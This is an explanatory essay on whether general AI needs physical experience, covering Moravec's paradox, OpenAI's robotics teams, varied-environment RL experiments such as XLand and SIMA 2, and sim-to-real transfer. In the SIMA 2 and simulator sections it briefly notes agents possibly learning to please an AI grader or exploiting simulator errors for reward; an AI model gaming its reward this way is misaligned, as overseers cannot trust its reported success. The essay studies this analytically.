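In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined perception and movement over about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills that they do not notice how difficult they are.

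Brooks drew a different forecast from the same history, but Moravec's observation fits better with the order in which AI abilities have arrived. Both sides can cite Moravec, though, since he also thought that human reasoning depends on much older knowledge of sensing and moving.

Another possible explanation is that AI has more data to learn from in mathematics, because people write down far more about it than about grip. If evolution explains the difference, physical skill is intrinsically difficult and may continue to take a lot of training, but if data explains it, robots could improve quickly once somebody records enough movement. Both explanations could be true, and forecasts about robots depend heavily on how much each one contributes.

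In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) claims only that a task's difficulty for people correlates weakly, at best, with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This is a standard illustration of the paradox, but it also contains a counterexample, because machines matched people at this evolutionarily old visual skill years before AlphaProof reached medal standard in competition mathematics.

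In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. He has a point about selection, because researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are trivial or hopeless for both people and machines. The memorable examples are therefore the ones where the two differ. The gap between AI's ability to do mathematics and its ability to handle laundry still seems real, but a gap at one date doesn't show that abilities must arrive in a particular order.

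The argument shows only that a robot's clumsiness is weak evidence about whether AI can do science. Human-level thinking could therefore plausibly arrive before human-level dexterity, but this does not mean that dexterity must come last or that a system good at science will learn dexterity easily.

### OpenAI's two robotics teams

OpenAI has twice moved people out of a separate robotics team, for similar but distinct reasons. Its first team released Roboschool, a free robot simulator, in 2017, and in 2019 demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. The best version solved the cube between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the test, and could recover when researchers tied its fingers together or put a glove on it. OpenAI stopped this work in October 2020, but the decision became public only in July 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast.

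Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. VentureBeat reported him saying that this was holding the robotics work back, and that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress" wherever data was plentiful. His off-the-cuff estimate was that pretraining, the initial training of a model on a very large dataset, produced "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply. A spokesperson added that RL from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers provide the reward, had led to faster progress in OpenAI's RL research. Zaremba said that a robotics company would probably have carried on, but that some component needed for AGI was missing.

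By May 2024 OpenAI was hiring for a new robotics team, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), which summarizes Forbes reporting. OpenAI also worked with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, until Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the rebuilding of OpenAI's robotics team to January 2025 and gives its aim as general-purpose robots that would push progress towards AGI. OpenAI spent heavily on physical data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, cites a Business Insider investigation that found about 100 people collecting robot data in San Francisco in three shifts. In September 2026 OpenAI was still advertising robotics jobs with base salaries of up to $500,000.

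Two months later, on 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, an article for Fortune. The researchers joined the main research organisation, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the product division. OpenAI presented the change as a way to speed up robotics. A spokesperson said that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on Sora, which generates video and so has to model some physics implicitly. According to the spokesperson, general-purpose models including GPT-6 Astra had since turned out to be directly applicable to robots.

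Cost may have played a part. Shao notes that OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the previous year to abandon "side quests". OpenAI still says it is developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show in 2027.

In 2020, OpenAI judged that working on robots was a slow route to general intelligence. By 2026, it saw general intelligence as a good way to develop robots. The success of ChatGPT makes the 2020 judgement look right, though nobody knows what the same money would have achieved in robotics. The 2026 judgement is much newer. Together, they show one company acting on the digital-first argument. This is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe but weaker evidence that they are correct, especially as the company returned to robotics between the two judgements.

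### How supporters of physical experience reply

One reply is that digital training may stop improving AI at about the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier". Today's systems learn mainly from human abstractions, such as words and equations, so they may be unable to form new concepts from raw data, an ability that has been a major factor in scientific progress. If so, faster practice on human-made problems would not help much, and AI might need to learn by interacting with a less processed source of data. As with Silver and Sutton's "echo chamber", though, telescopes and laboratory sensors could supply that data instead of robots. Genewein and colleagues also think that large groups of fast, human-level systems might far exceed human ability even if no single system crossed the barrier.

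Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which summarises the Fortune report, includes several more practical objections from roboticists. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University points out that language models are slow and run on remote servers, so a robot that depends on one needs a constant connection. He still sees a place for small, specialised models on the robot's own computer. Pete Florence, a cofounder of the robotics company Generalist, says it is unclear whether any current model will dominate robotics in the long run.

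Other obstacles have little to do with intelligence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter whose writers attended the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, concluded that "the robots still suck". A year earlier, one roboticist had told them that a finished general-purpose robot brain would be only about 20 per cent of the way to real impact on the world. If that is roughly right, neither a highly capable digital system nor a highly capable policy trained by embodied RL would quickly produce robots that can do a plumber's job.

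Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, argues that robotics companies have robots already working in factories and the data they produce, which the AI laboratories lack. These robots could provide much more feedback for training. At 576 attempts each, 100,000 working robots would make 57.6 million attempts a day, four times as many as the coding system, and customers would be paying for the robots. Getting to 100,000 is difficult because customers want robots that already work, and those robots spend most of the day repeating what they can do.

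## Whether training in many environments produces general ability

Researchers who expect general ability to come from experience hope that varied training environments will produce it. An agent trained on only a few tasks can earn its reward by memorising what worked. The hypothesis is that with enough different tasks, memorising no longer works well, and the agent earns the most reward by learning skills that also work on new tasks.

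An agent that trains in a single maze can memorise a route, such as "left, left, right", without ever looking at the walls. If a program generates a new maze for every attempt, a memorised route is useless, and the agent has to learn to find its way by looking at the maze. That skill works in any maze but doesn't help with a crossword. Training in many environments could therefore produce general ability at mazes without producing general intelligence, so the important question is how far a skill transfers beyond the tasks used in training.

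### When an environment favours general agents

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an environment can reward general intelligence without producing it. Training changes a network in small steps, each meant to improve its score. If an agent has become good at a game through narrow tricks, every small step towards a more general strategy may make it play worse. In that case, the agent will keep using the tricks, even if a general intelligence would score far higher.

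The easy paths hypothesis, as Ngo calls it, is that many environments reward general intelligence and allow it to develop in small steps. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks. Ngo is unsure which is right, but he takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously because researchers once thought that chess, Go and StarCraft would require general intelligence, and training on them produced programs that could only play those games. He adds that no training set can cover everything people want a general AI to do, so its ability has to extend to tasks very different from the ones it practised.

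Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since humans became capable of mathematics in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo replies that only a species that became intelligent can ask the question, so it will always find a suitable environment in its past, however rare such environments are. He lists features that may have mattered, including large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. He also expects that if other animals had as many neurons as people, with no extra energy needs and no changes to their bodies, most species would still not discover advanced mathematics within a hundred million years. Nobody can run that experiment, so it mainly makes his intuition explicit.

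Readers raised two good objections to the essay. One reader argued that researchers already had plenty of environments their agents could not master, so a shortage of environments was not holding them back. Ngo replied that his claim was mainly about the coming decades, and asked whether anyone given 10,000 times more computing power would know what to train on. Another reader argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned many human-like concepts from text alone, so its weaknesses came from the design of the network. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 made the environment seem less important than he had thought.

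The later progress of language models is evidence for both sides. They learned more from text than Ngo expected, which supports the easy paths view. But developers have also added a great many purpose-built RL tasks, which they probably wouldn't have done if the choice of environment made no difference.

### Experiments before 2025

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) tested the effect of variety by introducing Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. For each game, agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and then played levels they had never seen. All the agents trained for 200 million steps, so those with more levels did not get more practice. With small training sets, agents in almost every game did much better on familiar levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many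 as 10,000 levels.

In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. A larger training set is normally harder to fit, so this suggests that practice on one level helped with others, as the hypothesis predicts.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the order became random, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even the successful agents had learned only one game each, so training on 10,000 levels only enabled them to play more levels of that game.

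DeepMind then varied the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D space in which up to three players move among coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A program builds the terrain and creates goals by combining simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" and "be near a yellow sphere". Hide and seek needs only one condition per player, since the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to avoid being seen. Players earn reward for every moment their goal is met.

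After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. These included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had not trained on. This is a low standard, because meeting the goal briefly during a two-minute game is enough. But the training also helped the agent learn new tasks. About 30 minutes of further training on one could improve its performance drastically, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

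However, ordinary RL on a fixed mix of varied XLand tasks did not produce a capable agent. Stooke and colleagues needed a system that kept adjusting the tasks to the agents' current ability, and each generation of agents also learned from the one before. This is what we would expect from Ngo's distinction, since a space of tasks can reward general skill and still be hard to learn from.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced XLand's next agent, AdA, and added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the sphere into a purple cube. These rules were often hidden, so AdA had to work them out. It got several tries at each task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. It kept its memory between tries while its network's weights stayed fixed, so any improvement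 came from what it had noticed rather than from further training. On new tasks that people had written by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as human players who had practised in XLand.

AdA's ability to adapt also depended on its architecture. Agents could adapt in these tasks if they used attention, the mechanism that language models use to look back over earlier text, but not if they used a standard recurrent network, an older kind of memory. This gives some support to the reader who blamed GPT-3's weaknesses on its architecture.

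The expanded XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but all of them recombine a short list of shapes, colours and relations, so they are less varied than the count suggests. A combination lock with 40 dials of ten digits each also has 10⁴⁰ settings, and someone who has opened a thousand of these locks has learned one skill. XLand's tasks differ from each other more than the locks do, and some require cooperation or tool use.

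Gato, another DeepMind system, covered tasks that had much less in common. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network on 604 tasks, including holding conversations, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted records of these tasks into tokens and trained the network on them much like a language model. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold many skills, but that does not mean each skill improves the others. *RoboCat* (2023) followed Gato's training procedure with 240 robot tasks, and its developers still used between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations for each new task on a real robot.

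*Kinetix* (2024) measures the value of broad practice more directly. The researchers trained an agent for five billion steps on random physics tasks, then compared how well it and new agents learned unfamiliar tasks. Broad training helped on average and made a large difference in three of the four tasks shown in detail. In two of these, which involved hopping and walking, the experienced agent could not do the task at first but became competent with practice, while the new agents did not succeed consistently. In the fourth task, which involved steering around obstacles, the experienced agent learned more slowly than the new ones. Broad practice seems to make many new tasks easier to learn, but it may not help with a particular one.

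### SIMA 2

The most ambitious recent test is SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. It sees the same screen as a human player and presses virtual keys and mouse buttons, with no access to the game's code. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. The agent trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games (Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim and Wobbly Life). Most of the training data came from people playing these games, so SIMA 2 first learned by imitation. The team then trained it with RL on tasks whose completion a program could check, such as collecting a particular object.

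SIMA 2 completed 65 per cent of the test tasks in its training games, compared with 31 per cent for its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71 per cent for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The tasks started from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the menus, maps and objects were familiar. People often ran out of time when held to the agents' time limits, which could be as short as three seconds, so the gap between their score and SIMA 2's depends partly on those limits. SIMA 2 remained weak at combat and at gathering resources.

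The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never played, ASKA (a Viking survival game from 2024) and Minecraft (using the MineDojo set of tasks). SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 types of task at least some of the time, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had never played these games completed about 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team describe their agent as approaching this level, but warn against reading too much into the comparison, since people and agents failed for different reasons. The team counted only first attempts because players work out a game's mechanics within two or three tasks, so the comparison is with people at their least experienced.

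Much of SIMA 2's ability comes from Gemini. It can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its game data contained instructions only in English. It also correctly identified a campfire in ASKA that looks different from the campfires in its training games, a task SIMA 1 struggled with. Gemini's knowledge transfers especially easily to Minecraft, because the internet has a lot of writing and pictures about the game.

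But Gemini could not play well without game training. Flash-Lite alone completed 3.2 per cent of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. A model can evidently identify a campfire without being able to work out which keys to press to reach it. SIMA 2 seems to have learned how to act from human players, while Gemini helped it recognise where those actions applied. The evidence for this is confounded, because SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 also differ in their training data and methods.

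Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety. To do that, the team would need to train one copy of the same Gemini model on one game and another copy on ten, with equal amounts of data, and then test both in ASKA. If they did equally well, SIMA 2's success in new games would be due mostly to Gemini.

SIMA 2 also learned from its own experience in the game ASKA. One Gemini model suggested tasks, another scored the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it went from passing fewer than a quarter to passing all of them. Since Gemini scored the attempts, the agent might partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. The team's other test is less open to this problem. After practising on tasks that Gemini had proposed, the agent followed human instructions and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further through the game than the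 original SIMA 2. Practice in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds, also improved navigation in most of the natural scenes the team tested.

This may be the best evidence in the project for Silver and Sutton's view, since the agent learned the new skills without new human demonstrations. But it still needed human players to get started and a model trained on human data to evaluate it.

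In August 2026, Google DeepMind was still presenting SIMA 2 as its general game-playing agent. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe the next step as research in EVE Online, a space game whose thousands of players have built alliances and a working economy over more than 20 years. They want agents that keep learning, remember what happened long ago, and plan over weeks or months. Ngo lists dealing with other people among the things that may have made humans intelligent. However, the research will begin in an offline copy of the game, so at first the agents will not deal with the players who make EVE unusual.

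### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do. The model can be implicit in the agent's choices rather than a separate part of the agent, and the paper gives a procedure for extracting it.

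Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a cup in 80 per cent of its attempts, and an observer who does not know this rate wants to find out whether the robot knows it. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals for its next ten attempts, "lift the cup more than r times" or "lift it at most r times", and asks it to signal its choice with its first move. If r is 7, a robot that chooses well picks the first goal, which it has a 68 per cent chance of achieving. If r is 8, it picks the second, which it has a 62 per cent chance of achieving. From this switch, the observer can infer that the success rate is between about 74 and 84 per cent. With 100 attempts, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. To choose well at every value of r, the robot must have information about how often its grip works.

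The theorem extends this idea to every action and outcome in an environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees everything and has at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent's choices involve no randomness. Goals can consist of up to n steps in sequence, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The extracted model then satisfies

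$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result and P̂ is the extracted estimate. For the gripper, with P at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, the error can be up to 19 percentage points if n is 11, but only 6 if n is 101. Even with δ at 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit at n = 101 is 8 points. Long goals therefore demand accurate knowledge even of an agent that often fails.

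The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a cup slips in 1 per cent of lifts, then with δ at 0.1 and n at 101 the error can be about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability. An agent can meet the conditions of the theorem and still have learned very little about rare accidents, which matter a lot for robots in homes.

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could reach longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate, even though each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Real robots see only part of their surroundings, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to such agents.

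The theorem counts against Brooks' suggestion that a robot can look at the world again instead of keeping a model of it. Looking again may be enough for simple jobs, but not for an agent that can pursue long goals of many kinds. Brooks' can-collecting robot is consistent with the theorem because it pursued very few goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model of the world.

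None of this shows that RL will produce such an agent. The proof assumes an agent that is already competent and shows what it must know. Similarly, anyone who can find the quickest route between any two streets in London must know a lot about the city, but wandering around at random won't necessarily teach them that. RL might get stuck at a narrow skill, as Ngo fears, and the theorem would still be true.

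The theorem also covers only new goals within a single environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires additional causal knowledge. An agent that could reach every goal in XLand would model its coloured spheres very well but would have no model of chemistry. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. If Sutton is right that the world is too large for any agent to model fully, there must also be many-step goals that no agent can reliably achieve.

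### From games to science, language and planning

The experiments give good evidence that training in varied environments helps within a family of environments, whether those are levels of one game or games with shared objects and controls. There is much weaker evidence that practice in such worlds leads to ability in science, language or planning in general.

AdA comes closest to science, since it experiments to discover hidden rules. But XLand's designers gave all of those rules the same form, in which certain objects meet and others appear, and AdA has to find out which rule applies. Nothing in its training required it to invent a new kind of rule, as scientists often have to, and as Newton did when he explained falling apples and the Moon's orbit with one law.

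The SIMA Team found that training Gemini on many games made it better at games but worse at other tasks. By the end of training, the resulting agent, SIMA 2, scored 8 per cent lower than the original model on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 20 per cent lower on difficult science questions. These are relative changes, so a science score of 60 would become about 48. The team call the losses modest, and they are small compared with those in other projects, where training on actions has destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team had mixed ordinary Gemini data into the training to protect these abilities. The result does not rule out that physical experience can help reasoning, because most of the data consisted of human players' key presses rather than the agent's own actions. Some researchers have also reported gains in reasoning from training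 on games.

Planning shows a similar division of labour. SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning. For a harder task, building a campfire from a diagram, the team added Gemini Pro to work out the steps and instruct SIMA 2. The planning therefore came largely from a model trained on digital data, while SIMA 2 carried out the movements.

Supporters of embodied learning could reply that ten games are too few, and that general reasoning might appear with thousands of sufficiently different worlds. This is possible, and Procgen gives it some support, since agents trained there needed thousands of levels before they stopped relying on memory. But digital tasks can be varied too, so supporters of robot training still have to show that physical worlds offer a kind of variety that digital tasks lack.

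## How far simulation can replace the physical world

An agent that learns in a video game can be useful inside the game, but a robot policy has to work on a physical machine. Simulation is faster than physical practice. According to *Physical AI*, NVIDIA produced 780,000 simulated trajectories for its humanoid model GR00T N1 in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations.

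Policies trained in simulation usually perform worse on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is every difference between a simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's returns in the two. No simulator is perfect, so the reality gap never closes entirely, but the performance gap can be small if the policy is robust to the differences.

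### Why a simulated policy fails

Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from contact between objects. Real materials deform under pressure and friction changes with speed, but most simulators save computing time by treating a contact as a few points or a spring. MuJoCo, for example, lets objects overlap slightly to keep the calculation smooth. This is harmless in many tasks, but when the task is to push a peg into a tight hole, a simulated peg can slide in where a real one would jam.

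Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies, so a simulated paper cup does not crumple. Better methods exist for cloth and sponges, but someone has to measure how stiff and slippery a particular sponge is. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a paper on learning from robot failures, says the mismatch between real and simulated objects is particularly large for deformable ones.

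The simulated robot's body also differs from the real one. Most simulated motors respond instantly, while real ones lag. A gripper that moves at half a metre per second and responds 40 milliseconds late is two centimetres from where it would be in simulation. Real motors also weaken as the battery drains, which few simulators model.

Simulators commonly imitate sensor noise by adding small random errors of constant size. Real depth cameras, which measure distances, instead tend to lose whole patches of the image at object edges and on shiny or transparent surfaces, such as a drinking glass. Ordinary cameras add lens flare and distortion, and the lighting in a real kitchen may be unlike any in the training images.

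RL can make these problems worse because it reinforces any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator. If a numerical error gives the cup a small upward push, the policy may learn to rely on the push. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful attempts with smaller time steps and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

### How small errors add up

A policy that is slightly worse at each step can be much worse over a whole task. Suppose a gripper chooses ten actions a second and any mistake ruins the attempt. In simulation it makes a mistake once in 10,000 actions, and on the real robot once in 1,000. Over 20 seconds, or 200 actions, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time in simulation and 82 per cent on the real robot. Over two minutes, or 1,200 actions, the figures are 89 and 30 per cent. The gap grows from 16 percentage points to 59, even though the error rate per action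 stays the same in both settings.

A mistake can also put the robot in a situation it has never practised, where further mistakes are more likely. For policies that copy demonstrations, *Physical AI* cites a proof that the added error can grow with the square of the task's length, because a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more later steps that each mistake can spoil. If the robot also trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, and can recover from each mistake with limited further error, the total grows only in proportion to the task's length. Recovery is much easier in some tasks than in others.

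### Tuning the simulator

The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match, which is called system identification. Engineers send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and change the simulator's friction, mass and motor delay until the movements match. The tests have to involve the physical properties that matter for the task. A grip that never slips, for example, reveals little about sliding friction. Matching movements also don't guarantee that the simulator's settings are correct, because a strong motor with a heavy load can move much like a weaker motor with a light one.

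Tuning a simulator doesn't help if it lacks the relevant mechanism. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that keep stalling when they pull on an office drawer, although the simulated drawer opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper that the simulator lacks, so engineers have to discover it and add it. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulating collisions, makes the same point about tuning any fixed set of physical parameters.

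Another option is to train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real motion, and use it to correct the simulator. This can capture effects that nobody has identified, but the correction may be wrong at speeds or loads outside the measured range.

### Domain randomisation

Measurements always leave some uncertainty, and real cups vary anyway. Domain randomisation therefore trains one policy across many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real world falls somewhere among them. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation when the physics changes, calls it the dominant remedy. Training searches for the policy that achieves

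$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right]$$

where ξ is one full group of simulator settings, such as friction, mass and lighting, p is the distribution from which the program draws them, and J(π; ξ) is the policy's expected return under those settings.

*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) trains a drone to fly through a swinging gap. The drone starts about two metres away, displaced by up to a metre in any direction and turned by up to 40 degrees. The gap swings on a pendulum between 0.5 and 1.5 metres long. The program also shifts each corner of the gap in the drone's view by up to 10 pixels.

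Averaging over many simulated settings makes a robot more cautious. Suppose a quick grip lifts a cup whenever the cup's friction coefficient is above 0.5 and fails otherwise, while a careful grip works 70 per cent of the time at any friction. If the simulator draws the coefficient evenly between 0.4 and 1, the quick grip succeeds 83 per cent of the time, so training favours it. If the range is 0.1 to 1, the quick grip succeeds only 56 per cent of the time, and training favours the careful one. For a real cup with a coefficient of 0.8, widening the range reduces the success rate from 100 per cent to 70.

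*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that randomising simulation parameters widely tends to produce overly conservative policies and makes training harder and less stable. It therefore helps to measure the real system first and randomise around the measured values. A policy with memory can avoid some of these problems because it can, for example, infer from its first few movements how slippery a cup is and then choose its grip.

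### Teachers, rebuilt scenes and mixed data

A simulator contains information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction under each foot. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns by RL with access to this information. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher using only the sensors that the real robot has. The student has to infer the missing information from recent history. For example, a foot that slides further than expected is probably on slippery ground. Because the teacher learned by trial and error, human demonstrations do not limit what the student can learn.

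Engineers can also rebuild real scenes in simulation from photographs or scans. In tests of one such system, SplatSim, policies trained only on simulated images succeeded 86 per cent of the time on real hardware, compared with 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data, according to *Physical AI*.

Training in several loose copies of a scene can work better than training in one exact copy. In another experiment that *Physical AI* describes, policies trained in a single faithful replica succeeded in 25 per cent of their attempts in the real scene. Policies trained in several looser copies, which kept the features that mattered for handling the objects but varied other details, succeeded in 90 per cent. The looser copies probably worked as domain randomisation around a sensible starting point.

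Another remedy is to train on simulated and real data together. Across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average. In a study of robots pushing objects across a table, it raised the success rate two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce. But the gains levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data. They also depended more on the accuracy of the simulator's physics than on how realistic its images were.

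### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand was an early and ambitious test of domain randomisation. Training began in a single simulated environment, and a program widened the range of each simulation setting as the policy improved, a method OpenAI called automatic domain randomisation. OpenAI did not try to match the physics of the simulated Rubik's cube to those of the real one.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) compares this method with manually chosen ranges on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. With manually chosen ranges, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 over ten trials on the real hand. With automatic randomisation and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on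 the real hand. The two policies scored similarly in simulation but differed almost fivefold on the real hand. A much longer training run raised the real-hand average to 32.

OpenAI also gave each cube policy ten trials. The best policy completed half of a difficult scramble six times and all of it twice, hence the 60 and 20 per cent mentioned earlier. (Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, and easier to set up.) In those trials, the cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the same policy completed half the scramble twice and never finished it. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so the experiment tested dexterity rather than puzzle-solving.

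Hardware also changes over time. When OpenAI retested an older block-turning policy, unchanged, on its updated equipment, the average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.

### A walking robot and a racing drone

Walking transferred much more completely from simulation to a real robot. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated hills and steps. RL alone failed to learn to walk on this terrain in a reasonable time, so they trained a student policy to imitate a teacher policy. The student used a history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensor, without a camera. As in XLand, a program kept adjusting the terrain to the policy's ability.

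Lee and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation only on rigid ground, yet the real robot, ANYmal, walked through mud, snow and running water. At the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground spaces, the policy controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure. In separate tests, ANYmal climbed steps up to 13.4 centimetres high while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its weight, although it had never carried a load in simulation. Lee and colleagues concluded that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary.

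Swift, a racing drone, reached the level of human champions in 2023. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained its policy in 50 minutes on one workstation, using 100 simulated drones in parallel. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and continued training in a simulator that reproduced those differences. They did not randomise the drone's physics. In addition to the 50 seconds of data, they had used other real flights on the same track to fit the simulator's aerodynamics.

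Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions (five of nine, four of seven and six of nine) and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots' cameras produced four times as many images per second as Swift's. Swift also could not recover from a crash as the pilots could, and a change in lighting could make it fail. It flew this track at least as well as the champions, but it had not learned to race in general.

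### Humanoids and hands in 2025 and 2026

Legged robots now routinely walk with policies trained entirely in simulation, according to *Physical AI*. More athletic movement still seems to benefit from real data. A 2025 method called ASAP first trains a humanoid in simulation to follow recorded motions, then runs the policy on the real robot and records how it moves. A network learns from the robot's recorded movements how to alter each simulated action so that the simulated body moves as the real one did, and the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, ASAP reproduced agile movements more accurately than system identification or domain randomisation.

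Training on a variety of robot bodies also helps. In another 2025 study, researchers trained walking policies on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies. Adding more bodies improved performance on unfamiliar ones much more than adding data for the same bodies did. The best policy could control two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1, without further training.

Dexterous manipulation has also advanced, but less evenly. GraspVLA, a model trained on a billion frames of simulated grasping, can grasp real objects without practising on them. Turning an object within the hand is harder. The Chinese robotics company Galbot (2025) announced DexNDM, which combines a learned model of a hand's dynamics with policies for rotating different objects. Galbot says it can rotate anything from tiny parts to books, with the hand facing up, down or sideways. The announcement gives no success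 rates, so it doesn't show how much DexNDM improves on OpenAI's hand.

### Why walking and flying transfer better

A walking robot mostly makes contact with the ground through its feet, and a drone in flight touches nothing, so the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and engineers can measure that in advance. A gripper's success also depends on the object, and a house contains thousands of objects that nobody has measured. Mistakes are also easier to correct in walking and flying. A robot that slips can often take another step, and a drone can correct its course many times a second, but a gripper that knocks a glass off the table can't undo the mistake.

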